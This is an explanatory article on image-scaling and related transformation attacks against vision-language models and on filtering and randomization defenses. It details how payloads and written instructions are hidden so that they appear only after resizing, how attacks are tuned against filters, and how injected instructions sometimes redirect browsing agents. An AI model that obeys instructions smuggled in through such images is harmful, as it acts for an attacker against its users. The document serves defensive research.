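# Signal processing defenses against transformation-based attacks on vision-language models

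## How an image reaches a vision-language model, and how attackers use the resizing step

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use VLMs to read documents, review uploads and operate web browsers. Software usually shrinks an image before the model receives it, and may also compress or crop it, so the model often receives different pixels from the ones a person sees. A transformation-based attack exploits this difference. The attacker prepares an image that looks harmless at full size but shows other content, the payload, after the software has processed it. The payload can be another picture or a written instruction.

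Signal processing, the branch of engineering that deals with sampling and filtering, offers several defenses. Software can filter the image properly before discarding pixels. It can also randomize the transformation so that the attacker cannot plan for it, or run the model on many noisy copies of the image, which gives a mathematical guarantee against small changes. Some researchers place the defense outside the filter, for example by showing users the image that the model receives. How well these defenses work depends on how the payload gets through the resizing step, which varies between attacks.

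### From upload to patches

Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, gives the example of a scanned A4 page of 1,075 × 1,520 pixels. Software decodes the file into a grid of pixels, then checks the grid against two limits. On the standard tier, which covers Claude models earlier than version 4.7, neither side may exceed 1,568 pixels, and the image may take up at most 1,568 patches, which are blocks of 28 × 28 pixels. The scan is within the pixel limit but needs 39 × 55 = 2,145 patches. The software therefore shrinks it to 924 × 1,307 pixels and pads the bottom edge to reach a multiple of 28, which leaves 33 × 47 = 1,551 patches. The resizing ratio β, the source width divided by the output width, is about 1.16. By default the software does this without notifying the developer, who can choose to receive an error message instead.

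The patches go to the vision encoder, a neural network that turns each one into a list of numbers. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) says that in the open Qwen3-VL models, a small network then merges each 2 × 2 group of encoder outputs into one visual token, a unit that the language model processes alongside the words of the prompt. *Can't Find Waldo* (Schild and de Melo, 2026) treats the whole path as a causal chain, in which detail lost during preprocessing is unavailable to every later step. Later steps also don't receive the original pixels, so they can't compare them with the processed image to find content that preprocessing created.

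How much an image shrinks depends on the system's design. Fixed-size systems resize every image to the same dimensions. Google's *Vision understanding* lists 224, 448 or 896 pixels per side for PaliGemma 2, and 896 for Gemma 3, with an option to scan larger images in pieces.

Tiled systems cut a large image into squares and encode each square separately. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano V2 VL* (2025) describes a model that resizes the image so that both sides are multiples of 512, then cuts it into 512 × 512-pixel tiles and reduces each tile's 1,024 patches to 256 tokens. Tiling preserves detail but does not eliminate downscaling. The model in *Qianfan-VL* (2025) receives 448 × 448-pixel tiles plus a copy of the entire image, shrunk to the same size, to convey the overall scene.

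Variable-resolution systems use more tokens for larger images, up to a limit. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes the field's gradual shift toward these systems, and *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) reports that the Qwen family made the change with Qwen2-VL. Gemma 4 resizes each image to fit a budget of 70, 140, 280, 560 or 1,120 tokens, which the developer chooses, and Google's *Media resolution* lists about 280 to 2,240 tokens per image for Gemini 4. Schild and de Melo note that models such as Pixtral and the Qwen series also downsample images that exceed the budget.

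In practice, the results vary widely between models. The following figures come from applying the published rules of Google, *Qianfan-VL*, OpenAI and Anthropic's *Vision* to one 4K screenshot (3,840 × 2,160 pixels). The figures for the fixed-size models hold if the software squeezes the whole frame into the square.

| System and setting | Design | Width after resizing | β (horizontal) |
|---|---|---|---|
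| PaliGemma 2, smallest version | Fixed size | 224 | 17.1 |
| Gemma 3, single view | Fixed size | 896 | 4.3 |
| Qianfan-VL, whole-image copy | Tiled | 448 | 8.6 |
| gpt-5.1, high detail | Tiled | 1,365 | 2.8 |
| Claude, standard tier | Variable | 1,456 | 2.6 |
| Claude, high-resolution tier | Variable | 2,576 | 1.5 |
| gpt-6-astra, low detail | Variable | 512 | 7.5 |
| gpt-6-astra, high detail | Variable | about 2,100 | 1.8 |
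| gpt-6-astra, default | Variable | 3,840 | 1 |

At its default setting, gpt-6-astra does not resize the screenshot, and the interface rejects images above 30,000 patches instead of shrinking them. The newest defaults therefore remove much of the downscaling that attackers depend on, but cheaper settings and whole-image copies reintroduce it. Applications may also shrink images themselves. Anthropic recommends resizing before upload to save time and tokens, in which case the resizing runs in whatever image library the developer uses. The companies' sizing rules give the new dimensions but not the method for computing the new pixels, which determines whether a scaling attack is possible.

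### Sampling, aliasing and filters

Shrinking an image means describing it with fewer samples. Fine texture corresponds to high frequencies, which are patterns that repeat many times over a short distance, and slow changes of brightness correspond to low frequencies. *Adversarial Preprocessing*, by Quiring, Klein and colleagues, applies the Nyquist–Shannon theorem to image scaling. The theorem requires a sampling rate of at least twice the highest frequency in the signal, so a grid of samples can unambiguously represent frequencies only up to half its sampling rate, called the Nyquist limit. An image shrunk by a factor of β has one sample for every β source pixels. Its Nyquist limit is 1/(2β) cycles per source pixel, so the narrowest stripes it can show repeat every 2β source pixels.

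When β = 4, the narrowest stripes that a row of output pixels can show repeat every 8 source pixels. Suppose the source row contains finer stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, with brightness values 100, 65, 10, 10, 65, and then 100 again. The simplest way to shrink the row is to keep only every fourth pixel. Counting from zero, the software keeps pixels 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16, whose values are 100, 65, 10, 10 and 65. The output has the same sequence as the source, but each cycle now covers 20 source pixels instead of 5, so the stripes appear four times as broad. Someone who sees only the output can't tell that the source had no broad stripes. This effect, in which frequencies above the Nyquist limit appear as false lower frequencies, is called aliasing.

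The remedy is to remove the fine stripes before sampling with a low-pass filter, which suppresses fine detail and keeps slow variation. Area scaling is a simple low-pass filter that replaces each block of source pixels with its plain average. Applied to the same row, it gives 46, 60, 60, 46 and 38. This reduces the false stripes to a quarter of their former contrast but does not eliminate them, because a plain average is an imperfect low-pass filter.

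Most resizers do something between these two extremes. They place a set of weights, the kernel, over the source row and add up the weighted pixels. With s for the source row, w for the kernel and p for the position in the output, the new pixel is

d(p) = Σ w(pβ − u) · s(u), summed over the source positions u.

The kernel moves β pixels for each output pixel. Its width k is the number of source pixels it spans in one direction. Nearest-neighbor scaling, which copies single pixels as in the stripe example, has k = 1. Bilinear scaling in its basic form has k = 2 and blends two neighbors in each direction. Area scaling has k = β, so every source pixel affects the output. Quiring and colleagues traced scaling attacks to the relationship between k and β, because when the kernel is much narrower than its step, most source pixels have no effect on the output.

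### The two objectives of a scaling attack

From a distance, the striped row above looks evenly grey at full size but shows broad bands when shrunk. A scaling attack creates this kind of difference deliberately, so that the shrunken image shows a picture the attacker chose instead of bands. Quiring and colleagues call this "targeted aliasing" and state two objectives. Let S be an ordinary source image, T the payload, and A the image the attacker submits.

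- **O1:** the shrunken image shows the payload, scale(A) ≈ T.
- **O2:** the full-size image still looks like the original, A ≈ S.

An attacker can easily meet either objective alone. One who ignored O2 could submit the payload itself, but any human reviewer would notice it. Meeting both is harder, and the standard formulation is an optimization problem in which the attacker looks for the smallest change to S that brings the shrunken result within a set tolerance of T. When more source pixels contribute to each output pixel, the attacker has to alter more of them, which makes O2 harder to meet. Most of the argument about filtering concerns this tension between O1 and O2. To test O1, Quiring and colleagues checked whether a classifier assigned the shrunken image to the payload's class. For a VLM and a written payload, the test is whether the model reads the text.

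Xiao, Chen and colleagues introduced the attack in *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019). They aimed it at image classifiers, almost all of which required a fixed input size at the time. Their best-known example is a picture of sheep, 672 pixels wide and 224 high, that becomes a picture of a white wolf when software shrinks it to 224 × 224. The default scaling methods of the Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch frameworks were all vulnerable. The researchers also attacked four commercial cloud services without knowing how these processed images. They needed at most 150 test images to infer the input size and scaling method, because few combinations are in common use. They hid an image of a sheep in each of 935 unrelated photographs. The services of Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent labeled every photograph "sheep" or "goat", and Microsoft Azure tagged more than 60% of them "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9.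 The attack needs a sizeable gap between input and output dimensions, and hiding a dark image in a white one leaves visible dots. Xiao and colleagues did not establish whether the attack works against area or Lanczos scaling, and they warned against assuming that those methods are safe.

### Three families of attack

Several kinds of manipulated image can make a VLM report something a person did not notice, and a filter affects each kind differently.

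In a **scaling attack**, the attacker hides a payload in an image's fine detail, and aliasing makes it appear when the image is shrunk for the model. The attacker has to closely match the scaling method and output size but doesn't need to know anything about the model, because the shrunken image is a picture of the payload. If the payload is a picture of a wolf, even a perfectly robust classifier would correctly label the shrunken image as a wolf.

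A **scale-dependent image** hides a payload in its coarse structure, which fine detail masks at full size. Shrinking the image removes the fine detail and leaves the payload. This does not depend on aliasing, so it happens even with a good filter. Hybrid images, which vision scientists proposed in the 1990s, use the same idea, combining the coarse structure of one picture with the fine detail of another. A well-known one looks like Albert Einstein from nearby and like Marilyn Monroe from across the room.

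Li, Cai and Wang (2025), in *SemVink*, tested 11 VLMs on 112 such images with concealed words or objects. When asked directly, the models found 0–5% of them at full size. Shrinking the images to 32–128 pixels raised recognition to 91–100%. That success rate looks too high as a general estimate. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When MLLMs miss what humans read*, chose their own reduced sizes when they ran the same benchmark on four newer off-the-shelf models, which scored 9–34%. Part of the gap may come from the questions, because Li and colleagues allowed follow-up hints that contained the correct answer.

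The cause is clearer than the size of the effect. Peng and colleagues held the number of visual tokens at 64 and compared more and less heavily filtered versions of images from a content moderation system. Stronger low-pass filtering raised Qwen3.5-9B's transcription score from 29 to 67 out of 100, so fine texture was a main obstacle to reading the text. Human participants scored 98.6 on the same images at full size, so a payload hidden from a model is not necessarily hidden from people, and O2 is not automatic in this family.

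Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, used this effect to attack VLMs with written instructions. They counted an attempt as successful only if a VLM failed to report the instruction at 512 × 512 pixels but reported it at 64 × 64. The average attack success rate (ASR) over four commercial models was 58.75%. It fell to 17.7% at an output size of 128 × 128 pixels and to 6.9% at 224 × 224. Few current systems shrink a 512-pixel image to 64 pixels, so the 58.75% rate describes a stress test more than a typical deployment. The success criterion also covers only what models report, and Zhao and colleagues don't claim that people would overlook the text.

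An **adversarial perturbation** is a small change to an image, optimized against a model to alter its output. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) gives the usual formulation, in which the attacker looks for a change δ that pushes the model toward a wrong or chosen answer while keeping a norm of δ, a measure of its size, below a budget ε. Adversarial perturbations and scaling attacks both keep the visible change small, but a perturbation exploits what the model has learned and does not need resizing, which may or may not weaken it. The payload does not have to exist as a picture at any size, and a person who inspected the exact pixels the model receives might still see nothing wrong.

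### What the attacker knows and wants

Researchers classify attackers by how much they know about the target system. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of it, a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs, and a gray-box attacker falls in between. Of the 65 empirical studies that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 36 assume black-box access, 16 assume white-box access, and the rest are gray-box or mixed.

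White-box access means different things for different families of attack. For attacks on a model's parameters, it usually means having the weights, which companies guard. For scaling attacks, Xiao and colleagues define it as knowing the input size and the scaling method. The input size is now often in the public documentation, and their cloud experiment suggests that keeping the scaling method secret gives little protection, at least when a system uses one of a few standard methods.

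An adaptive attacker knows the defense and designs the attack around it. Knowing the defense is separate from knowing the model. A defense that stops existing attack images may fail against new ones optimized to defeat it. Quiring and colleagues tested their defense against both kinds of image. Zhao and colleagues allowed the attacker one round of adjustment, which is a weaker test than allowing unlimited attempts.

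VLMs have also changed what attackers aim for. The worst outcome of an attack on a classifier was a wrong label, but a VLM follows instructions and may act on text in an image as though the user had written it. This is prompt injection through images, and it matters most when the model can send messages, click buttons or call other software. In 2025 security researchers demonstrated scaling attacks of this kind on deployed products. However, a VLM doesn't always follow the injected instructions it reads. When Zhao and colleagues placed their images in web pages that an AI agent was browsing, the agent noticed the instructions more often than before, but they changed its behavior in only about 4% of cases.

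## The case for proper low-pass filtering

The most direct defense against a scaling attack is a resizer in which every source pixel affects the output. Quiring and colleagues argued for this defense in 2020, in the first detailed study of why the attacks work. Because a resizer is a short formula with known weights, they could work out which pixels it uses and how much of an image an attacker has to change. Attacks on trained models are hard to analyze because the models are complex.

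### Why a few pixels can control the output

The altered pixels in a scaling attack lie where the resizer takes its samples, one every β pixels. A grid of dots with that spacing has a frequency of 1/β, which is twice the Nyquist limit of the shrunken image. A proper low-pass filter would smooth out the grid before sampling, but a narrow kernel lets it through, which causes the targeted aliasing described earlier.

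How many pixels the attacker needs follows from the kernel width k and the resizing ratio β. A square source image with n pixels per side shrinks to n/β pixels per side, so the output has (n/β)² pixels. The resizer computes each of them from at most k² source pixels. Out of n² source pixels, the share r that can affect the output is therefore

r ≤ (k/β)².

A result above 1 means that neighboring kernel windows overlap, so the resizer uses some pixels more than once. If the horizontal and vertical directions differ, the bound is the product of the two kernel widths divided by the product of the two ratios.

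If the software resized the 4K screenshot from the previous section with a kernel of width 2, about 2.4% of the screenshot's pixels would determine everything the smallest PaliGemma 2 model receives. For a Claude model on the standard tier, the figure would be about 58%.

The attacker can raise β by submitting a larger image, up to the service's size limit, but the defender chooses the kernel. Quiring and colleagues showed the effects of β and kernel width k by hiding a picture of a cat in another image. With k = 1, the cat was invisible at β = 4, but at β = 1.3 the attack image was an obvious mixture of the two pictures. With β still at 4, the cat showed through when they widened the kernel to k = 2, and at k = 4 the attacker had to alter every pixel.

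"Adversarial Preprocessing: Understanding and Preventing Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning" concludes that a robust resizer has to meet two requirements. The kernel width k must be at least the resizing ratio β, so that the resizer skips no source pixels. The kernel's weights must also be close to equal, because otherwise an attacker can change only the heavily weighted pixels. Area scaling meets both requirements exactly. Kernels wider than β make attacks harder still, because each source pixel then contributes to several output pixels and the attacker has to satisfy conflicting constraints on its value. The drawbacks are some blur and a longer running time.

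For security, an even spread of weights matters more than a sharp cutoff. The standard in signal processing textbooks is slightly different. A textbook low-pass filter keeps everything below the Nyquist limit and removes everything above it, which requires uneven weights, some of them negative. Lanczos scaling approximates that filter. Area scaling is cruder, and in the stripe example it left a quarter of the false contrast in place.

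### The arithmetic at β = 4

At β = 4, each output pixel corresponds to a 4 × 4 block of 16 source pixels. Suppose an attacker wants to raise one output pixel by 120 grey levels on the 0–255 scale.

Under nearest-neighbor scaling, the attacker raises one source pixel by 120 grey levels and leaves the other 15 unchanged. The root-mean-square (RMS) change is √(120²/16) = 30 grey levels.

Under area scaling, the average of the whole block has to rise by 120, so the 16 changes must add up to 1,920. The smallest RMS change that achieves this is 120, which comes from raising every pixel by 120. Concentrating the change on fewer pixels helps little, because no pixel can rise by more than 255, so at least 8 of the 16 would have to change even if the block started out black.

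Engineers usually express such differences as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels (dB):

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / RMS change).

A higher value means that two images are more alike. If the attacker makes the same change in every block, nearest-neighbor scaling gives 18.6 dB and area scaling gives 6.5 dB.

The calculation extends to other kernels. If the windows don't overlap and the weights w add up to 1, the smallest RMS change that shifts the output by t is t / (β√Σw²). For a given number of pixels, equal weights minimize Σw² and so maximize the change an attacker needs to make. The following values come from this formula, not from an experiment. The bilinear row assumes that each sample falls midway between source pixels, so four pixels share the weight equally.

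| Scaling method | RMS change at β = 4 | PSNR | RMS change at β = 10 | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbor | 30 | 18.6 dB | 12 | 26.5 dB |
| Bilinear, k = 2 | 60 | 12.6 dB | 24 | 20.5 dB |
| Area | 120 | 6.5 dB | 120 | 6.5 dB |

A larger source image helps the attacker against the first two methods but makes no difference against area scaling. With area scaling, each output pixel is the average of a block, and the average of the squared changes within a block can never be smaller than the square of the average change. For any pair of images, the RMS change at full size is therefore at least as large as the RMS change in the shrunken image that the model receives.

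That is a firm guarantee about the amount of change, but it doesn't ensure that a person would notice. Replacing one photograph with another changes most of the image by a lot, while adding a written instruction may require much less change. If faint lettering covers 5% of the output pixels and differs from the background by 20 grey levels, the RMS change is only 4.5 and the PSNR is 35 dB. Such lettering would no longer be a scaling attack, because it is also present at full size, but a hurried reviewer could overlook it.

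The same arithmetic applies to an existing attack image when the defender switches to area scaling. An image built for nearest-neighbor scaling at β = 4 has one pixel per block raised by 120. Area scaling averages this to 120/16 = 7.5 grey levels, which leaves a trace of the payload at one-sixteenth of its intended strength. Quiring and colleagues saw such traces in their own output images, where they could not make a classifier report the payload but sometimes prevented it from recognizing the original picture.

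### What the imaging libraries do

Most developers do not write their own resizer. They call one from a library, and the libraries differ in ways that their shared vocabulary hides. Quiring and colleagues read the source code of OpenCV 4.1, Pillow 6.0 and TensorFlow's image module (version 1.14), and found these kernel widths:

| Scaling method | OpenCV | TensorFlow | Pillow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbor | 1 | 1 | 1 |
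| Bilinear | 2 | 2 | 2β |
| Bicubic | 4 | 4 | 4β |
| Lanczos | 8 | not examined | 6β |
| Area | β | β | β |

"Bilinear" scaling means two different operations, depending on the library. In OpenCV and TensorFlow, the kernel has a fixed width regardless of the scaling ratio β. At β = 8, the bilinear kernel covers at most one source pixel in 16, and the bicubic kernel at most one in four. Pillow widens the kernel in proportion to β, so the whole image is covered at any ratio. The kernel's weights are unequal, but neighboring windows overlap heavily.

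The fixed widths even overstate the protection at some ratios. The standard bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos kernels have a weight of zero at every nonzero whole-number distance from their center. When a sampling position falls exactly on a source pixel, the neighboring pixels therefore get no weight, and the resizer copies that single pixel, just as nearest-neighbor scaling would. In the versions Quiring and colleagues examined, this happened at odd whole-number ratios in OpenCV and at every whole-number ratio in TensorFlow. An attacker who controls the size of the source image could cause this deliberately. The researchers did not exploit it in their tests, so their results for these two libraries may understate the danger.

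Defaults matter more than options because many developers never change them. Caffe, PyTorch and TensorFlow defaulted to bilinear scaling in the versions the study covered. PyTorch relied on Pillow, so it got the wide kernel. A developer who called Pillow 6.0 directly got nearest-neighbor scaling by default, the only method in that library without a wide kernel.

Pillow has since closed that gap by making bicubic scaling the default for its resize function, according to the release notes in Pillow's *7.0.0* (2020). However, Pillow always uses nearest-neighbor for images stored with a color palette or as pure black and white, so an application that resizes such a file before converting it to full color gets no filtering.

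The other two libraries still leave the filter off by default. According to its documentation, TensorFlow's current resize function defaults to bilinear scaling without antialiasing, the library's name for the low-pass filter. The function widens the kernel only if the developer turns antialiasing on. Keras 3, a popular interface for building neural networks, has the same two defaults, according to R Documentation's *Resize images to size using the specified interpolation method*. OpenGenus' *Different Interpolation methods in OpenCV* lists bilinear scaling as OpenCV's default too, with area scaling as a separate option. *Learning OpenCV* (Bradski and Kaehler, 2008) already listed linear interpolation as the default.

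Openly released VLMs are less exposed to this problem. *Certified Interface Aliases* (Cakiroglu, Buxton et al., 2026) examined 20 resizing configurations from the image processors of models such as Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Pixtral. All 20 used bicubic scaling and ran on Pillow or torchvision, PyTorch's image library. None used OpenCV or TensorFlow. The weak defaults are therefore more likely to matter in the application around the model, such as when a developer shrinks images with OpenCV before uploading them. The attacks that researchers demonstrated on deployed products in 2025 suggest that some commercial systems still used a weak resizer.

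### Repairing the pixels that the resizer uses

Area scaling dilutes the altered pixels without removing them, which is why a ghost of the payload remains. Quiring and colleagues designed a second defense, the selective median filter, to remove them altogether. It runs before an ordinary resizer, which can then stay as it is. At β = 4 with nearest-neighbor scaling, it works as follows:

1. From the scaling method and the two image sizes, the software calculates which source pixels the resizer will use. Here it is every fourth pixel in each direction.
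2. Around each of these pixels it places a window 2β wide and 2β high, in this case 8 × 8 = 64 pixels.
3. It leaves out every pixel in the window that the resizer will use, including the one in question, because an attacker may have altered them. About 60 pixels remain.
4. It replaces the pixel with the median of those that remain, which is the middle value when they are sorted by brightness.
5. The resizer runs on the repaired image.

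The median is a good choice because a few extreme values barely change it. To set it to a chosen value, an attacker typically has to change about half of the pixels in the window, which is roughly 30 here, compared with one for the unprotected resizer. Each of the remaining pixels falls into about four overlapping windows, so an attacker can reuse some changes, but a change that helps with one output pixel can make another one wrong.

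In an ordinary photograph, neighboring pixels are similar, so the median is usually close to the value the attacker overwrote. The filter therefore blocks the payload and restores the original picture. Quiring and colleagues also proposed a faster variant that copies a random pixel from the window instead of computing the median.

### Tests on image classifiers

Quiring and colleagues tested the two defenses on photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled images, using VGG19, a classifier that accepts 224 × 224 pixel images. They paired each of 600 source images with a random payload from a different class and divided the pairs evenly among five ranges of β between 2 and 10.

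The attack met objective O1, delivering the payload, if any of VGG19's five most likely labels for the shrunken image matched its labels for the payload. For O2, keeping the payload hidden, 36 participants said which of three classes they could see in attack images: the source's, the payload's or an unrelated one. The attack met O2 only if a participant named the source's class alone. The researchers also measured PSNR between the attack image and the source, treating values above 25 dB as a strong match and values below 15 dB as a failed attack.

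The question alerted the participants to what might be hidden. A moderator who glances at an upload would probably miss more. The study is therefore a demanding test for the attacker and may make the defenses look somewhat better than they would in practice.

#### Ordinary attacks

Ordinary attacks delivered the payload against nearly every combination of library and method. They succeeded in 87% of cases even against Pillow's wide bilinear kernel, and the bicubic kernel was no better at stopping them. But filtering made the attacks easier to see. Participants spotted the payload every time against Pillow's bilinear and bicubic scaling, while they missed most of the attack images against OpenCV and TensorFlow once β exceeded 5.

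A wide kernel thus protects a system only if somebody looks at the full-size image. If a pipeline collects images from the web and passes them to a model without anyone looking at them, an attacker doesn't need to satisfy O2 and could submit the payload openly, which no resizer can prevent.

#### Attacks designed around the filter

The researchers then tried to break their own recommendations. They searched for attack images against Pillow in which only two pixels per kernel window could change freely and the rest could change by at most 10 grey levels. They tested 120 image pairs for each scaling method, with β between 4 and 5. The attack delivered the payload in none of the bilinear cases and one of the bicubic cases (0.83%), and that image showed obvious traces of the payload. The result rules out this way of limiting changes to the image, but other strategies might do better, and the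 researchers did not claim to have found the best one.

Two new attacks replaced the original, which did not apply to area scaling. The first spread small changes over the whole block, and the second changed as few pixels as possible but by a large amount. Both delivered the payload in every case, but the manipulation was always visible. The average PSNR was 8.6 dB for the first attack and 6.7 dB for the second, close to the 6.5 dB in the worked example. Most images in the second attack needed changes to around half of their pixels. The lowest share was 28%, and even then the source was no longer recognizable.

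In a harder test, the attacker could choose the source image. For each payload, the researchers picked the photograph that most resembled it after shrinking, then kept the 100 best pairs. The average PSNR rose to 16 dB for the first version and 12 dB for the second. By their own numerical rule, 16 dB is no longer a clear failure. They still counted these attacks as failures because they judged the payload visible in all the images, but they relied on their own inspection and did not report a participant study for the attacks on area scaling. The case for area scaling is strong when the source and payload differ a lot, but weaker when the attacker can find a source that already looks like the payload.

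The median filter stopped every ordinary attack that had worked against an unprotected resizer. Unlike area scaling, it also restored the correct prediction, with VGG19 assigning at least 99.6% of the attack images to the source image's class. Attacks that the researchers designed around the filter succeeded only when they could change about 40% of the pixels in each window. Changing 20% left clear marks, and study participants noticed the vast majority of these attacks. Other researchers later defeated the median filter.

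It is debatable how far these defenses have been proven to work. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) call robust scaling and image reconstruction "provably effective" in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, which is a stronger claim than the 2020 results support. The 2020 proof concerns the smallest number of changes needed to move a median, and it assumes that windows do not overlap, but the filter's windows do. According to the 2020 study, no general bound exists because the necessary changes depend on the pair of images. A practical drawback, according to the 2023 paper, is that operators don't learn of attacks that the filter silently neutralizes.

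#### A test of antialiasing alone

In *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2020) tested the simplest version of the remedy, turning on TensorFlow's built-in antialiasing option. One of the study's diagrams illustrates the bound from the beginning of this section. When TensorFlow shrinks an image from 100 × 100 to 5 × 5 pixels without antialiasing, each output pixel depends on four equally weighted source pixels. Those four are 1% of the 400 pixels in its block, which equals (2/20)². With antialiasing on, the weight spreads over a wide area around the same point.

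Lohn resized 1,000 ImageNet photographs to 2,000 × 2,000 pixels and hid another photograph from the set in each, at 299 × 299 pixels, the input size of the widely used classifier InceptionV3. At the resulting β of 6.7, about 9% of the pixels carried the hidden photograph.

| Images given to InceptionV3 | Names the visible picture | Names the hidden picture |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, default settings | 86.9% | 0.2% |
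| Attacked, default settings | 0.2% | 86.6% |
| Clean, antialiasing on | 85.0% | 0.2% |
| Attacked, antialiasing on | 82.1% | 0.3% |

With default settings, the classifier recognized the hidden pictures about as well as it recognizes ordinary photographs. Antialiasing reduced its accuracy on the hidden pictures to chance and restored most of its accuracy on the visible ones. The remaining gap of about three points probably comes from the faint trace of the hidden picture blurred into each image.

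Lohn also gave the same attack images to VGG16, which shrinks its input to 224 × 224 pixels, a different size from the one the attack targeted. The payload never appeared, because the altered pixels no longer lined up with the samples, but accuracy on the visible pictures still fell from 71.3% to 34.3%. Antialiasing brought it back to 67.7%.

These attack images were made by simply copying the payload into the sampled positions, without trying to overcome antialiasing, so Lohn claimed success only against the threat as posed in the study. The experiment shows that one setting stops existing attack images, but the evidence on attackers who plan around that setting still comes from Quiring and colleagues. The study also describes Pillow as safer because it shrinks images in several steps. Pillow is safer, but because it uses wide kernels. According to its documentation, it has used them for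 these methods since version 2.7.0, which made shrinking in several steps unnecessary.

### What carries over to vision-language models

All of these experiments used image classifiers, and nobody appears to have repeated them on a VLM. The arithmetic carries over, because a resizer works the same way whatever model follows it, but the tests of O1 may not. A classifier has to choose a few labels, and a faint wolf rarely outweighs a clearly visible sheep. A VLM can describe a photograph and also read text laid over it. Experiments on classifiers cannot show whether a VLM could read an instruction at one-sixteenth of its intended contrast.

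*Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) is the closest attack study. It attacked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with images up to about 4,400 pixels per side, adjusting each image according to the model's responses. Its two search methods succeeded in 87% and 91% of trials, and success stayed between 86% and 92% across nearest-neighbor, bilinear and bicubic scaling. It did not test area scaling or compare results with antialiasing on and off. It reported visible distortion separately for each search method but not for each scaling method, so its results cannot show whether a wider kernel makes an attack on a VLM easier to see. It used only 20 images, and no human participants judged them.

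A correct filter is also not designed to stop payloads in an image's coarse structure. When Zhao and colleagues applied area scaling to their scale-dependent images, the attack's success rate on a VLM was 67%, compared with 68% without area scaling.

Cakiroglu and colleagues studied a different problem with filtered resizing on VLMs. They searched for pairs of images that look different at full size but become bit-for-bit identical after resizing. Area scaling, for example, averages each block of pixels, so brightening one pixel and darkening its neighbor by the same amount leaves the result unchanged. Bicubic scaling allows similar cancellations at many ratios, and they could construct such pairs for 17 of the 20 configurations. In one pair, based on a mathematics problem, a person counts three marks in one image and two in the other, while the model receives the same pixels for both.

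A wide, even kernel makes it harder to add content that only the model receives. But shrinking an image always discards information, so the model may not receive everything a person can see in the full-size image, and an attacker could exploit this to hide a detail from the model.

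## The case for randomized resizing and random transformations

A scaling attack works only if the attacker knows which source pixels the resizer will use. Area scaling removes that advantage by using all of them. Randomization instead makes the choice unpredictable by picking a new output size, padding, crop or mask for each image, so a resizer that samples the altered pixels in one run misses them in the next. Researchers first developed this defense against adversarial perturbations, which can also fail when the pixels move slightly.

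### How a random change breaks a scaling attack

Suppose an attacker hides a payload in an 896 × 896 pixel image for a nearest-neighbor resizer that produces 224 × 224 pixels. At β = 4, the payload occupies every fourth pixel in each direction. If the software produces 225 × 225 pixels instead, β falls to about 3.98, and the samples drift from the altered pixels by one source pixel for every 56 output pixels, lining up again only near the far edge. If the resizer rounds to the nearest pixel, the payload survives only in the four corners, about one-sixteenth of the output. Lohn's payloads disappeared for the same reason when the classifier had a different input size.

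A random shift of the sampling grid is easier to analyze. If the software shifts the grid by zero to three pixels in each direction, there are 16 equally likely alignments. A payload built for one of them appears one time in 16, and otherwise the model receives the ordinary picture. The attacker can cover more alignments by altering more pixels, which makes the change easier to see. For a payload that raises each output pixel by 120 grey levels, as in the earlier example, the arithmetic is:

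| Alignments covered | Chance that the payload appears | RMS change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 16 | 6% | 30 |
| 4 of 16 | 25% | 60 |
| 16 of 16 | 100% | 120 |

The change in the last row matches the one that area scaling requires. With randomization, an attacker needs a change that large only to succeed every time. An attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly may settle for the first row, because with a one in 16 chance per attempt, the probability of at least one success in 50 attempts is 96%.

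### Random resizing and padding

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to image classifiers, as a defense against adversarial perturbations rather than scaling attacks. Iterative attacks, which refine a perturbation over many steps, tend to fit one network and one exact input so closely that a small shift can make them fail. Single-step attacks are cruder but survive shifts better.

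The defense resizes a 299 × 299 pixel image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels per side, then places it at a random position in a 331 × 331 frame of zero-valued pixels. The sizes and positions together give 12,528 possible patterns, and the classifier doesn't need to be retrained.

For the main tests, Xie and colleagues used 5,000 ImageNet photographs that all four of their networks classified correctly. Randomization lowered accuracy on clean photographs from 100% to between 97.3% and 99.3%, depending on the network. They then compared three attackers: one unaware of the defense, one who optimized against a single fixed pattern, and one who optimized against 21 patterns at once. The 21-pattern test used 500 photographs. The figures below are for Inception-v3. The iterative attack is Carlini and Wagner's, and the single-step attack is the strongest version tested.

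| Attacker | Iterative: accuracy on the attacked version | Iterative: accuracy with random patterns | Single-step: accuracy on the attacked version | Single-step: accuracy with random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the defense | 0% | 96.9% | 33.0% | 52.4% |
| One pattern | 1.1% | 97.4% | 34.7% | 51.8% |
| 21 patterns | 0.6% | 62.9% | 30.4% | 32.8% |

In the last row, the attacker used fewer than 0.2% of the patterns, yet accuracy under the iterative attack fell by a third. Similar patterns have similar effects, so an attacker needs only a representative sample and can avoid attacking all 12,528 patterns, which Xie and colleagues considered computationally impossible. Other researchers soon defeated random resizing with expectation over transformation, which optimizes an attack for its average success over randomly drawn transformations.

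Two smaller experiments show how little change the defense needed against an attacker who had not planned for it. Enlarging the attack images from 330 to 331 pixels raised accuracy under the iterative attack from 2.6% to 97.8%. This test had only one possible pattern, so the defense worked because the attacker had not anticipated the resizing, not because the resizing was random. The other experiment added one row and one column of padding, which allows four positions. When the attacker optimized against three of them, accuracy was 0.8% at those three and 70.2% at the fourth.

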